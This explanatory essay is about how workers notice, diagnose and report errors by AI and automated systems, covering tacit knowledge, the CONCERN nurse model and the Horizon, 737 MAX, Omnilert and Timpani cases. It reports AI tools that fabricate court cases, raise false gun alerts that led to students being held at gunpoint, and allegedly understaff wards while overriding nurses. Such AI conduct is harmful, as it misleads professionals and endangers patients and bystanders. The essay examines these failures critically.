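Experts can also undervalue AI without rejecting it outright. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2023 that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment, so on average they gained less from the AI than they could have. The radiologists did make better diagnoses when they were given the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have.

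Most workplaces record only how often staff use AI output, which does not show whether they were right to reject it. In the Dutch study *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages over 16 weeks and ignored the AI's draft in 42% of cases. In one example, a patient with norovirus asked about sending in a stool sample. The AI drafted advice to send it after three weeks, while the clinician advised waiting until four weeks after the virus. The clinician may have corrected an error or simply been more cautious. Rejecting a correct draft does little harm here because the clinician only has to write the message as before, but a false override would be much more serious if it delayed an antibiotic.

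### Which errors and conditions favour interception

Workers seem most likely to catch an AI error when it conflicts with something definite they know from another source. For example, a doctor knows she did not apply a splint, and a hotline worker can see a family's history in the original records. An error that fits everything the worker can see is much harder to catch because the worker has to suspect it first. Automation bias and the rarity of errors both make that less likely.

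Organisations can make some errors easier to catch by showing the source next to the output. If a discharge document displayed "D/C" beside "discontinue", the doctor could check the expansion at a glance. This would probably work better than telling doctors to read more carefully, though the experiment in Ohio suggests that people may ignore contrary evidence when a prediction is more prominent. A hospital could test this by comparing how many wrong expansions doctors miss with and without the original abbreviation displayed.

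Omissions need a different approach, because there is nothing on the page to check. A doctor could write down the three or four most important points before opening the draft, then look for each one. This would use some of the time the AI was supposed to save, so it makes more sense for a complicated patient than for a child with a mild sprain.

Looking for a definite conflict should also reduce false overrides. A hospital could ask staff who reject an AI's advice to name, if there is time, the fact the AI got wrong or lacked. A reason such as "the record lists 92 kg but the scales show 54" is easy to check, and it helps the people who maintain the software see what to fix. A nurse with a justified but vague worry might keep quiet under this rule, so it would be safer to let her pause the order on a suspicion and require the reason only when someone cancels or changes it.

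None of this helps if the system acts before a person can respond. An organisation that relies on people to catch an agent's errors has to make the agent wait before it does anything irreversible, or limit it to actions that someone can undo.

The gentamicin error is easy to catch by these standards, because the nurse could see the patient and weigh him. If the AI had instead chosen a slightly less suitable antibiotic at the correct dose, she would have seen nothing wrong with the patient or the order. A hospital that assumed its nurses would catch the second kind of error as often as the first would greatly overestimate how many they catch.

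## Whether the knowledge that catches errors can be written down

The gentamicin nurse knew that the dose depended on the patient's weight, and she could see that the man in the bed weighed much less than 92 kg. Both facts are easy to write down, and a designer can then make the software ask for a recent weight so that no nurse has to catch that error again. If all the knowledge that catches errors were like this, designers could collect it once and build it into the software, and hospitals could rely less on the workers who supplied it. But if workers can't put some of it into words, or if there is always more to collect, hospitals have to keep those workers.

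Some of this knowledge consists of facts that nobody gave the system. The psychologist Paul Meehl described the standard example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). If a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, no sensible person would stick with the formula. Workers also learn patterns from practice that they have never recorded. A repair technician may know that a certain error code on one model usually has nothing to do with the part it names. Other knowledge is a skill that is hard to describe, such as recognising a friend's face.

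A broken leg takes only a few words to report, but nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter. Meehl's formula also had no input for the injury. A large language model could use that fact, which removes part of the problem, but somebody still has to type it in, and the person who knows it may not realise that the model lacks it. The Allegheny hotline workers could correct wrong scores partly because they had access to the original records.

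Meehl thought people should overrule formulas only sparingly. In a 1989 article with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, he argued that clinicians who are allowed to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and end up less accurate than the formula alone. A broken leg is a good reason to depart from it because it is certain and nearly settles the question. Most of the bail judges who overrode the algorithm seem to have mistaken ordinary cases for exceptions of this kind.

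### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who became a philosopher, wrote the classic account of tacit knowledge. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how they do it. Polanyi acknowledged that witnesses could convey much of what they knew about a face by choosing from police pictures of noses, mouths and other features, but they still could not say how they matched a picture to the nose they remembered.

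He also described an experiment in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People began to react to those syllables before the shock came, but could not say which ones they were. Polanyi attributed this to people relying on details while attending to what the details add up to. A nurse who wonders whether a patient is getting worse may rely on his colour, his breathing and the way he lies, without noticing any of them separately. If someone later asks her what she saw, she may leave out the detail that mattered.

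Even a correct description may be useless to the person who needs the skill. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi gave the rule that keeps a cyclist upright. A cyclist who starts to fall steers into a curve, and for a given angle of imbalance, the sharpness of the curve should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. No cyclist calculates this, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off. The rule may still help a machine, since an engineer could use it to build a bicycle that balances itself.

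The sociologist Harry Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) built on this point by distinguishing three types of tacit knowledge according to why people don't make it explicit. One type, relational tacit knowledge, is knowledge that people could state but don't, because they want to keep it secret, nobody asks, or they don't realise that others lack it. Collins had come across it in the early 1970s among physicists who were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. Of the laboratories he studied, only those that had been in contact with people who already had a working laser succeeded. Published articles alone were not enough, and some of the details they left out were simple, such as the need to keep a certain electrical lead short. People who happened to use a short lead didn't know it was worth mentioning.

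Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on the human body and brain. People can't apply it from a written rule, but scientists may be able to work out the rule and build it into a machine. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. A cyclist in heavy traffic needs it to judge what drivers in that city expect of her and which will give way.

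Collins held that machines could not acquire collective knowledge without taking part in society, and in *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018) he doubted that computers would master ordinary language until they did. Language models have since become fluent by training on text, so writing must contain traces of much more collective knowledge than he expected. The habits of a single ward may leave far fewer traces. A model can describe how nurses usually raise a concern with a surgeon, but its training text is unlikely to include which surgeon on a particular ward would be grateful for a call at three in the morning.

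### What a photocopier could sense

In the early 1980s, Xerox had a large photocopier that customers found too complicated. Its designers attached a computer that was supposed to guide people through each job as an expert would. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the company's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed first-time users. Her thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), which became the basis for her 1987 book, analysed where they got stuck.

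The user answered on-screen questions about her originals and the copies she wanted. The program then selected a plan for the job and displayed the instructions step by step. It chose each instruction by working backwards from the last step of the plan until it found a condition the user had not yet met, which let it skip steps she had already done. It moved on when she selected something on the screen or when a sensor registered a change, such as a closed cover or paper in a tray.

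Suchman encouraged people to work in pairs so that they would explain to each other what they thought was going on. She arranged her transcripts in four columns: what the users did that the machine could not detect, what they did that it could detect, how the machine responded, and the designers' reason for that response. Her best evidence of what people were trying to do was in the first column, which included their conversation, the way they looked around for a button, and how they interpreted an instruction. She compared the few actions the machine could detect to a view through a keyhole.

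In one session, two women wanted four copies of a document with several pages. The instructions were to load all the pages, but the women loaded only the first because older copiers took one page at a time. The sensor detected paper, which satisfied the condition for the next step, so the machine printed four copies of page one. "So it made four of the first?" one of them asked. Anyone who knew the copier would have realised from her question that she had misunderstood, but the program had no access to what she said. The screen displayed a message that the copies were ready, which she took as confirmation.

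She then replaced the first page with the second. The program was still at the end of the first job, which required an empty tray, so it displayed an instruction to remove the original. She thought she had already done that and was waiting for the machine to print, but it could not continue until she took the second page out.

The designers could have prevented this failure by having the program check that it had more than one page. Suchman acknowledged that such a test was easy to imagine, but pointed out that it would only be a substitute for hearing what the users said, and that other misunderstandings would be harder to test for. A copier built today with a microphone and a language model would probably catch this one from the woman's question. The 1980s machine was limited partly by its sensors. A hospital system that drafts orders from records is limited in a similar way, since it receives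 only what staff enter about the patient.

Suchman concluded more broadly that people act by responding to circumstances as they arise, and that a plan is one of the resources they use. She called this situated action. To illustrate it, she used the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin's comparison of European navigators with navigators from Truk in the Pacific. The European charts a course and tries to stay on it. The Trukese navigator sets off towards an island and steers by the wind, the waves and the stars. He can point to the island at any time but cannot describe his course. Suchman argued that all action is basically like his, however much planning comes before it.

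Gladwin's 1970 book about the navigators of Puluwat, an island in the same region, weakens this example. It describes how apprentices memorise the stars to steer by between many pairs of islands, so much of the knowledge could be told, at least to an apprentice with years to learn it. An outsider who asks an expert to explain a skill and gets no answer may have found relational tacit knowledge and mistaken it for something deeper.

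### The argument over plans

In one of Suchman's films, two men struggle comically with the copier. According to Duguid (2012), in *On rereading. Suchman and Situated Action*, one was a senior computational linguist and the other was Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence. Newell's long-time collaborator Herbert Simon later became one of Suchman's main critics.

In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) argued that computer programs that work with symbols can model situated action. By a symbol they meant any pattern in memory that stands for something and that a system can compare with other patterns. Symbols in this sense don't have to be words, and people don't have to be aware of them. A driver who follows a bend without thinking about the steering wheel could be applying a stored rule to turn left when the road curves left. Her eyes and brain do a lot of work to recognise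 the curve without her noticing. So a programmer might be able to model how she drives even if she can't explain it.

Vera and Simon also thought Suchman underrated plans. She had written that canoeists plan a route through rapids but effectively abandon it once they are in the water and rely on their skills instead. Vera and Simon replied that experienced canoeists would find this very odd, because a good plan includes ways to recover. The canoeist dodges a rock, then heads back to the planned route, which itself keeps her away from most of the rocks. They noted that Suchman had partly conceded this on the same page, where she allowed that a plan can put the canoeist in a good position to begin.

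Suchman (1993), in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*, maintained that plans are resources for action and do not control it. Duguid agrees that critics such as Vera and Simon misread her as proposing situated action as an alternative to planning, when her subject was how people use plans. An instruction to load all the originals is part of a plan, but the person following it still has to work out what "all the originals" means for the papers in her hand. Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, objected to the word "symbol", accusing Vera and Simon of a category error for treating brain processes as the same kind of thing as the symbols people read and write.

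Later events favour Vera and Simon's conclusion that machines can have such skills, though not their method. Cars now drive themselves through cities, but they rely mostly on neural networks trained on examples instead of on hand-written rules. Vera and Simon also accepted that the world is too complex for any internal model to capture fully, so a robot needs continual feedback to correct its model. Suchman found something similar at the copier, where the program got too little feedback to detect that its plan no longer matched what the user was doing.

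### Stories about broken machines

The anthropologist Julian Orr studied the technicians who repaired Xerox's copiers. Their manuals led from an error code through a series of tests to a repair. *Talking About Machines* (1996) describes how often these procedures failed, because machines of the same model aged differently and customers used them in different ways. Technicians learned what the manuals left out from stories they told one another over meals and while they worked. In one case, a technician and a more senior specialist were working on a copier that kept crashing in a way that did not match its error codes. They swapped about a dozen stories of earlier failures until they found a diagnosis that fitted, and the case then became one of the stories told among their colleagues.

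A story can include details that a manual leaves out, such as what misled the last technician and what finally revealed the fault. The listener also learns who has seen the fault before and might know more.

Duguid points out that the technicians made it look as if they had followed the instructions, because the company expected them to. This hid how inadequate the instructions were and what the technicians had learned by improvising. Any organisation that depends on patchwork risks missing both.

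Xerox managed to write much of this knowledge down. In the 1990s its researchers helped technicians build Eureka, a shared database of repair tips. Technicians wrote the tips under their own names, and experienced colleagues checked them. The system spread from France to many other countries. Much of what Orr had found in the stories was therefore relational knowledge, which people could state once they had a reason to and somewhere to put it. But Xerox could not collect this knowledge once and then do without the technicians, because each new model broke down in new ways that someone had to discover.

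James Scott, a political scientist at Yale, argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that large schemes often fail because planners ignore local practical knowledge, which he called *metis*, a Greek word. One of his examples is the advice Native Americans are said to have given European settlers in New England, to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. The advice is easy to write down, and it works better than a date in an almanac because oak leaves come out later in a cold spring. But it only helps where oaks grow and someone checks their leaves.

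Scott also described harbour pilots, who take over from a ship's captain near port because they know the local currents and shoals. Their knowledge of one harbour is of little use in the next. A company that sells the same software to 500 hospitals has a similar difficulty. It could in principle record that the scale on one ward reads two kilos too high and that another ward's patients often arrive with someone else's old notes. But it would have to do this for every hospital, and update the record whenever a ward bought a new scale. The ward's own staff are the people most likely to notice that an entry is out of date.

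Scott did not think all local knowledge was worth saving. People who have matches don't need to know how to light a fire with flint. If beds weigh patients automatically, a nurse's ability to estimate weight by sight will matter much less, though she may wish she still had it when a bed gives a wrong reading.

### Learning from examples

Software now recognises faces very well because engineers trained it on large numbers of labelled pictures, without anyone writing down the rules. The economist David Autor, who in 2014 gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the difficulty of automating what people can't explain, discussed machine learning as one way around it. If this works for tacit knowledge in general, such knowledge is no reason to keep workers, because a model can learn it from records of what they do.

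A model can only learn from cues that are in its data, however. Suppose 1,000 patients have a recorded weight of 92 kg, and 20 of them now weigh less than 60 kg. If nothing else in the records distinguishes the 20, a model can learn that 2% of such weights are badly wrong but not which ones. More data of the same kind would only make the 2% more precise. In symbols, the best the model can do is estimate

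$$\Pr(\text{error} \mid \text{record})$$

while the nurse can estimate

$$\Pr(\text{error} \mid \text{record, appearance of the patient})$$

If the records include the date of each weight, the model may learn that old weights are wrong more often and flag patients whose weights are old. That would be useful, but someone would still have to weigh those patients.

Training data also need the right answers. If nobody noticed a wrong dose, a model would learn to treat it as correct, and even when someone catches an error, there is often no record of what was wrong. A hospital that wants a model to learn from the errors its nurses catch would first have to record what each nurse saw and whether the nurse was right. Machine learning was supposed to make much of this recording unnecessary.

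### Nurses' worry as a warning sign

Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before they can say why. Gooske Douw and colleagues in the Netherlands tried to put this sense into words by reviewing earlier research and listing signs that made nurses worry, such as changes in breathing, agitation, or a patient saying he doesn't feel well. The list also included a nurse's conviction that something was wrong when she couldn't give a reason.

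A 2016 study of about 3,500 patients on surgical wards tested a written list of signs that make nurses worry. Of these patients, 102 died unexpectedly or needed an unplanned move to intensive or high-dependency care. The study measured how often each method would rank a patient who had deteriorated above one who had not, where 50% is chance. A nurse's bare statement that she was worried did so 81% of the time, the list 85%, a standard score based on vital signs 86%, and the score and list combined 91%. Putting the worry into words therefore seems to have lost little of its value. But a nurse had to fill in the list, and some of its items were still her own impressions.

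A later American system, CONCERN, uses nurses' worry without asking them about it. According to CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients*, nurses who are worried about a patient monitor him differently. They may take his blood pressure more often than the rules require, or check him at an unusual hour. CONCERN applies machine learning to the frequency and timing of nurses' records, and to some of what they write, to produce an hourly risk score that the care team sees as green, yellow or red.

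The designers had noticed that electronic records removed an old way for nurses to raise the alarm. On paper, a nurse could circle a value in red or put a coloured note at the front of the chart. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, a 2021 paper on the model, explains that electronic records have no equally visible cue, and that other staff rarely look at the comments in which nurses record their concerns. In KMWorld's *Tacit knowledge contributes to better hospital patient outcomes*, Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University, who led the work with Kenrick Cato, gave examples of what nurses notice. A patient may be unusually pale, or his blood pressure may take longer than expected to recover after a nurse turns him in bed.

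The researchers tested CONCERN in two American health systems, randomly assigning 74 hospital units to work with or without the score. The trial ran for a year at each site. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with the score, compared with 0.95% in the others, or four fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions. The physician Peter Liu's review of the trial reports 60,893 hospital stays and a 35.6% reduction in the risk of death at any given moment. Patients in the units with the score also went home more than half a day earlier on average and had a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis, according to the American Medical Informatics Association.

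This is unusually good evidence for a hospital prediction tool, since few have lowered deaths in a randomized trial. The reason it worked is less clear. Warning systems based on vital signs have had mixed results, as NEJM Journal Watch notes, but the trial did not randomly assign any units to use one for comparison. KMWorld reports that CONCERN detected deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than models based on physiological measurements. That is a maximum, so the usual lead may be much shorter. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a 2026 review of randomized trials, says the benefit of such systems may depend on every step from measurement to treatment, as well as on the algorithm. Liu raises the question of intensive-care capacity, since an early warning does little good if there is no bed for the patient.

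If the model works as its designers intend, many patients with a red score already had a nurse who was worried about them. Part of the benefit may have come from getting other people to act on that worry. A doctor who would have put off a nurse who reported a vague feeling may come at once for a red score.

CONCERN shows that a machine can capture knowledge nobody has stated. The programmers did not need to know that one nurse had noticed a pale face and another a slow recovery, because both nurses went back to check sooner. But the model captured only how that knowledge changed what nurses did. It cannot recognise pallor, and it gets no signal from a patient no nurse has looked at. Rossetti told Columbia University Irving Medical Center that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions.

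Its signal also depends on nurses being free to decide when to check a patient. Suppose that 1% of patients deteriorate, and that nurses make extra checks on 30% of those patients and 3% of the rest. Among 10,000 patients, they would make extra checks on 30 who deteriorate and 297 who don't, so a patient with extra checks would have about a 9% chance of deteriorating. If the hospital then ordered the same extra checks for everyone, that chance would fall to 1%. The records would contain more checks, but their frequency would no longer help the model predict which patients will deteriorate.

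Several changes that hospitals might make for good reasons could have a similar effect. Wearable monitors take readings at the same rate whether or not a nurse is worried. An AI scribe could write comments in the same style for every patient. If a hospital cut nursing hours because CONCERN was working well, nurses might have no time for the extra checks, and the score could stay green for a patient who was getting worse. AMIA links CONCERN to its campaign to reduce clinicians' documentation time. That campaign is compatible with CONCERN if hospitals cut the entries required for every patient and leave nurses time for the ones they choose to make.

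The score can also affect the behaviour it measures. A red score may prompt nurses to check a patient more often, which could keep the score red, while a green score may reassure a nurse who would otherwise have checked again. A hospital could test for this by occasionally hiding the score on a few randomly chosen units and comparing how often nurses check patients with and without it.

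## What happened when the people who noticed failures were not heard

In three well-documented cases, someone realised that a system was wrong and people came to harm anyway. In a fourth, nurses say the same is happening now, and their employer disagrees. Two of the systems, the British Post Office's accounting software and the flight controls of the Boeing 737 MAX, were not AI. But courts and investigators have examined them more closely than almost any AI failure, and the people who used them faced the same four steps of noticing a problem, diagnosing it, having the authority to act, and reporting it.

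### The Post Office's Horizon system

In 1999 the Post Office began equipping its branches with Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Self-employed managers, known as subpostmasters, ran most of the branches. If a branch had less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office made the subpostmaster pay the difference.

Horizon was sometimes wrong. In October 2015 a manager in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording the arrival of £8,000 in cash when the screen did not move on. She pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the cash four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu then found more than 100 similar incidents from the previous five years.

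Branch managers easily noticed such shortfalls because they regularly counted their cash. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, phoned the helpline 91 times as his apparent losses grew to about £25,000. Finding the cause was much harder, because a false shortfall looks exactly like a theft. The gentamicin nurse could settle her doubt with a set of scales, but a branch manager who might know she had taken nothing could not prove it, and Fujitsu held the detailed records. Many managers later testified that the helpline had told them nobody else was having this problem.

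They also had little authority. For most of the period, a manager could not mark a shortfall as disputed in Horizon and had to accept the figure to keep trading. Some paid the shortfall from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew to be wrong, and the Post Office prosecuted them for false accounting.

The law also made it harder to challenge the computer. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts then presumed that a computer was reliable unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. This saves time when nobody has reason to doubt the computer, but branch managers who doubted Horizon needed evidence that only the Post Office and Fujitsu had. In October 2010, days before the branch manager Seema Misra went on trial for theft, a Post Office lawyer received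 a report on a Horizon bug that had affected about 60 branches. Nobody told her defence about the report, and she was convicted and sent to prison.

Reporting failed because the Post Office received the managers' reports but treated them as excuses. One manager who blames the software may be lying or mistaken, but hundreds of complaints about the same software are evidence that something is wrong with it. Only the Post Office was in a position to put those complaints together. Its chair, Nigel Railton, admitted in a Post Office statement (2025) that it "did not listen to postmasters".

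In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. More than 900 managers were wrongly accused, according to the BBC. A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, the inquiry found that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty. It also found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

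That volume covers the human impact and compensation. The rest of the report was delayed until September 2026 at the earliest, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, and the police were waiting for it before recommending charges. NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* lists a BBC story from 1 December 2026 in which the police said they were focusing on 15 suspects.

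### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was very high. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down in that situation. False sensor readings triggered MCAS in the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes. The software relied on one sensor at a time. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, a Boeing engineer asked in a 2015 email whether this made it vulnerable to a sensor failure, but Boeing kept the design.

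Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the regulator's agreement. Boeing assumed that pilots would treat any malfunction as a runaway stabiliser, an older fault in which the movable surface on the tail shifts by itself, and would cut power to its motor. It expected them to react within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to react and judged the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the tests behind Boeing's assumption had not reproduced the other alarms a faulty sensor would set off.

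On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew took off from Bali in a 737 MAX with a faulty sensor. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, the airspeed readings disagreed, and the nose kept dropping. Bloomberg reported that an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser motor. They did so and flew on to Jakarta. Afterwards the captain reported that his instruments had disagreed, but not that the column had shaken or that the crew had cut the power. Mechanics worked on the faults he had listed and cleared the aircraft to fly. It crashed the next morning as Flight 610, flown by a different crew, with 189 people on board.

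The crew from Bali noticed the problem, understood it well enough to stop it, and had the authority to do so, but their report was incomplete. The captain could not have named MCAS because he did not know it existed. The next day's crew also noticed the problem but failed to diagnose it. Indonesian investigators listed both the missing information about MCAS and the incomplete report among the factors that contributed to the crash.

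In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, leaders of the American Airlines pilots' union told Boeing officials that the crew had not even known the system was on the aircraft, and urged Boeing to act faster. A Boeing vice-president replied that he did not know whether understanding the system would have changed the outcome. The following month, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

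In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. By then Boeing had told airlines about the procedure, and the crew cut the power to the stabiliser. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The vice-president may have been partly right that information was not enough, but that made the quick fix the pilots had demanded more urgent.

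### The AI gun alert in Baltimore County

Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, uses an AI system from the company Omnilert that searches security camera images for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged a student who was eating Doritos with teammates after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

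- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert issued an alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Two school safety officials and a police department official reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours.
- **7:23 p.m.** The first police officer arrived.

Four students sued in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Guardian*, the complaint describes at least six police cars and many officers with drawn guns. The officers allegedly ordered the students to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found nothing. The students also allege that Omnilert's human reviewers had looked at the image and forwarded it without spotting the mistake. No court has yet tested these claims.

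The district's reviewers noticed and diagnosed the error within two minutes, but they lacked the authority to stop others from acting on the alert. They could cancel it in Omnilert, and the system texted the cancellation to everyone concerned, but anyone who still had the original alert could call the police. Principals were supposed to receive alerts only "for awareness purposes".

The principal had opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the image. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that this could make someone miss the cancellation text, The Baltimore Banner reports. The principal told investigators about trying to contact safety staff and noticing the cancellation only after speaking to the police.

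Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Extra recipients can help by stopping errors, but here each one could also restart an error that someone else had stopped. If each recipient had a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a cancellation and sending for the police, 1,000 false alerts would lead to about one needless police response with one recipient and about fifteen with fifteen recipients. The Inspector General recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts.

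False alerts were common. The system had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required the police. A principal who knew this would have had good reason to doubt the alert even without seeing the cancellation. But a gun could kill people, so it might be sensible to call the police about even a 1% chance of one if there were no quick way to check.

The district responded mainly by retraining staff, which is one of the weaker kinds of safety measure. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation* proposes sending cancellations automatically into the police dispatch system and having dispatchers check an alert's status before they send officers. The committee represents the students, but its proposal would have helped regardless of who was at fault, because it does not depend on a principal seeing a text message.

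### Nurses and the Timpani scheduling tool

HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital chain in the United States, has introduced an AI scheduling tool called Timpani at about 130 of its 190 locations since 2023. It developed the tool with the software company Palantir. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) summarises an investigation by *WIRED*, in which nurses said that Timpani schedules too few nurses, or too few experienced ones, and often ignores their requests.

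Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida, said she requested 50 specific shifts over four months and Timpani gave her different ones more than half the time. On some recent shifts, all four of her colleagues were junior, and she had to delay care for the sickest patients while she guided these colleagues. El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that nurses in Wells and Park's study said they had to work six shifts in a row.

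HCA replied that nursing leaders, not Timpani, make the final decisions. It denied that the tool is meant to cut staffing at patients' expense and said it keeps improving Timpani with nurses' feedback. One of its executives wrote that the tool had reduced the time managers spend on scheduling and helped HCA keep its nurses, and that more than 98% of schedules include a mix of skills and experience. That figure does not measure whether there are enough nurses, and it is compatible with Retzloff's account. If it refers to shifts, a ward with two shifts a day could still have as many as 14 a year without such a mix.

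Another pair of claims is harder to reconcile. HCA says nurses have to work, on average, 1% of the days they request off. Lee Barker, a nurse in Missouri, said that within a year of Timpani's arrival, practically every nurse at their hospital had been scheduled to work on a requested day off. If each nurse requests 48 days off a year and the 1% falls at random, about 38% of nurses would have to work at least one of those days. For 95% to be affected, the rate would have to be about 6%. Both claims could be true if Barker's hospital is much worse than average, and HCA could settle the question by publishing the rate for each hospital.

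Nurses can easily notice a short-staffed shift, but they can't tell whether the software, a budget target or a lack of applicants caused it. Their union, National Nurses United, says HCA has refused its requests for information. The sharpest dispute is over who has the authority to change schedules. Nurses told *WIRED* that some local managers could at first edit Timpani's schedules, but that problems now go to a central team in Nashville, which reviews appeals without speaking to the nurses. If so, the nursing leaders who make the final decisions may be people who can't see the ward. Wells and Park describe a fictional nurse, based on real nurses' accounts, who spends a week looking for anyone who can override the scheduling system.

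The nurses have not shown that patients came to harm. Barker says workplace injuries rose in Timpani's first year, but other changes at the hospital could have caused the rise. HCA could investigate by comparing injuries and patient outcomes at each site before and after Timpani arrived, and with sites that do not have it. Angelique Russell, a former HCA data science manager, alleges in a lawsuit that the company routinely deleted the data Timpani used, which made it impossible to audit how well the tool worked, and dismissed her for raising concerns. HCA had not responded in court by October 2026. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reported that nurses planned to protest in Tampa on 2 December and demand that HCA end its contracts with Palantir.

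### What a larger set of incidents shows

If failures like these are common, a larger collection of incidents might reveal a pattern. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) looked for a gap between what workers wanted from AI systems and what they got. They started with all 1,256 incidents in a public database, used an AI model to pick out 286 that happened at work, and analysed the 214 that involved tasks they had asked workers about. The study's headline figure of 1,524 is the number of reports, mostly news articles, rather than separate incidents.

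For each task, workers who knew it well rated how they would want an AI system to behave on 12 scales, such as imaginative versus practical and fast versus explainable. The AI model then read the news reports and judged whether the system involved had done the opposite of what workers wanted, and whether the incident would have happened anyway. By this method, 179 of the 214 incidents (84%) came at least partly from a mismatch with workers' preferences.

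The most common mismatch, in 59% of the mismatched tasks, was a basic system where workers wanted a precise one. The next most common were systems that were simple instead of insightful (27%) and general instead of personal (24%). In legal work, the main problem was imaginative systems that invented court cases. Incidents with systems that were too fast and explained too little became less common over time, while incidents with overly imaginative systems increased after 2022.

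The 84% figure is less striking than it looks because the database only includes cases where something went wrong. A system that has just made a serious mistake will usually seem imprecise in hindsight, and hardly any worker would ask for an imprecise system. The study also did not compare these systems with ones that worked well, some of which may have been just as far from workers' preferences.

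De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attribute about three quarters of the mismatched tasks to developers. But they surveyed 197 American developers about what they would want for each task, and had no evidence that these developers had built the systems that failed. The survey is better evidence that developers and workers generally have different priorities. For example, on some personnel tasks developers cared more about speed and workers more about explanations. The researchers add that developers' choices may reflect their employers' priorities, in which case asking developers to listen more would achieve little.

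In one incident that closely resembles the nurses' complaint about Timpani, an automated system kept sending technicians out because of false alarms, and engineers said that even the automation team could not turn it off. But the study did not record whether anyone had consulted the workers in each case, so it cannot show that consulting them would have prevented the incidents.

### The moral crumple zone

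In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied the nurses at Duke, described how the person nearest an automated system's failure can take the blame for it despite having little control over the system. This protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Many early accounts blamed the operators for misunderstanding what was happening.

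The idea makes two claims that can be checked separately: that the person took the blame, and that the person had little control.

| Case | Who took blame early on | Who else could have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Branch managers | The Post Office and Fujitsu |
| 737 MAX | Pilots and Lion Air's mechanics | Boeing and the US regulator |
| Kenwood High School | The principal, along with Omnilert and the district | Those who designed the alerts and the rules for cancelling them |
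| Timpani | Nobody yet for a specific injury | HCA |

Horizon fits both claims and goes beyond them. Unlike the Three Mile Island operators, who took the blame for failing to prevent a real accident, many branch managers took the blame for losses that existed only in the software. The Post Office also gained money from this, because managers paid it to cover the false shortfalls.

The 737 MAX case partly fits this pattern. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive suggested that the pilots had not completely followed procedures, but most of the blame later shifted to Boeing, which agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal fraud charge. US prosecutors charged only one person, a Boeing technical pilot who had dealt with the regulator about training. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. An employee of the company that builds a system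 can also end up in the crumple zone.

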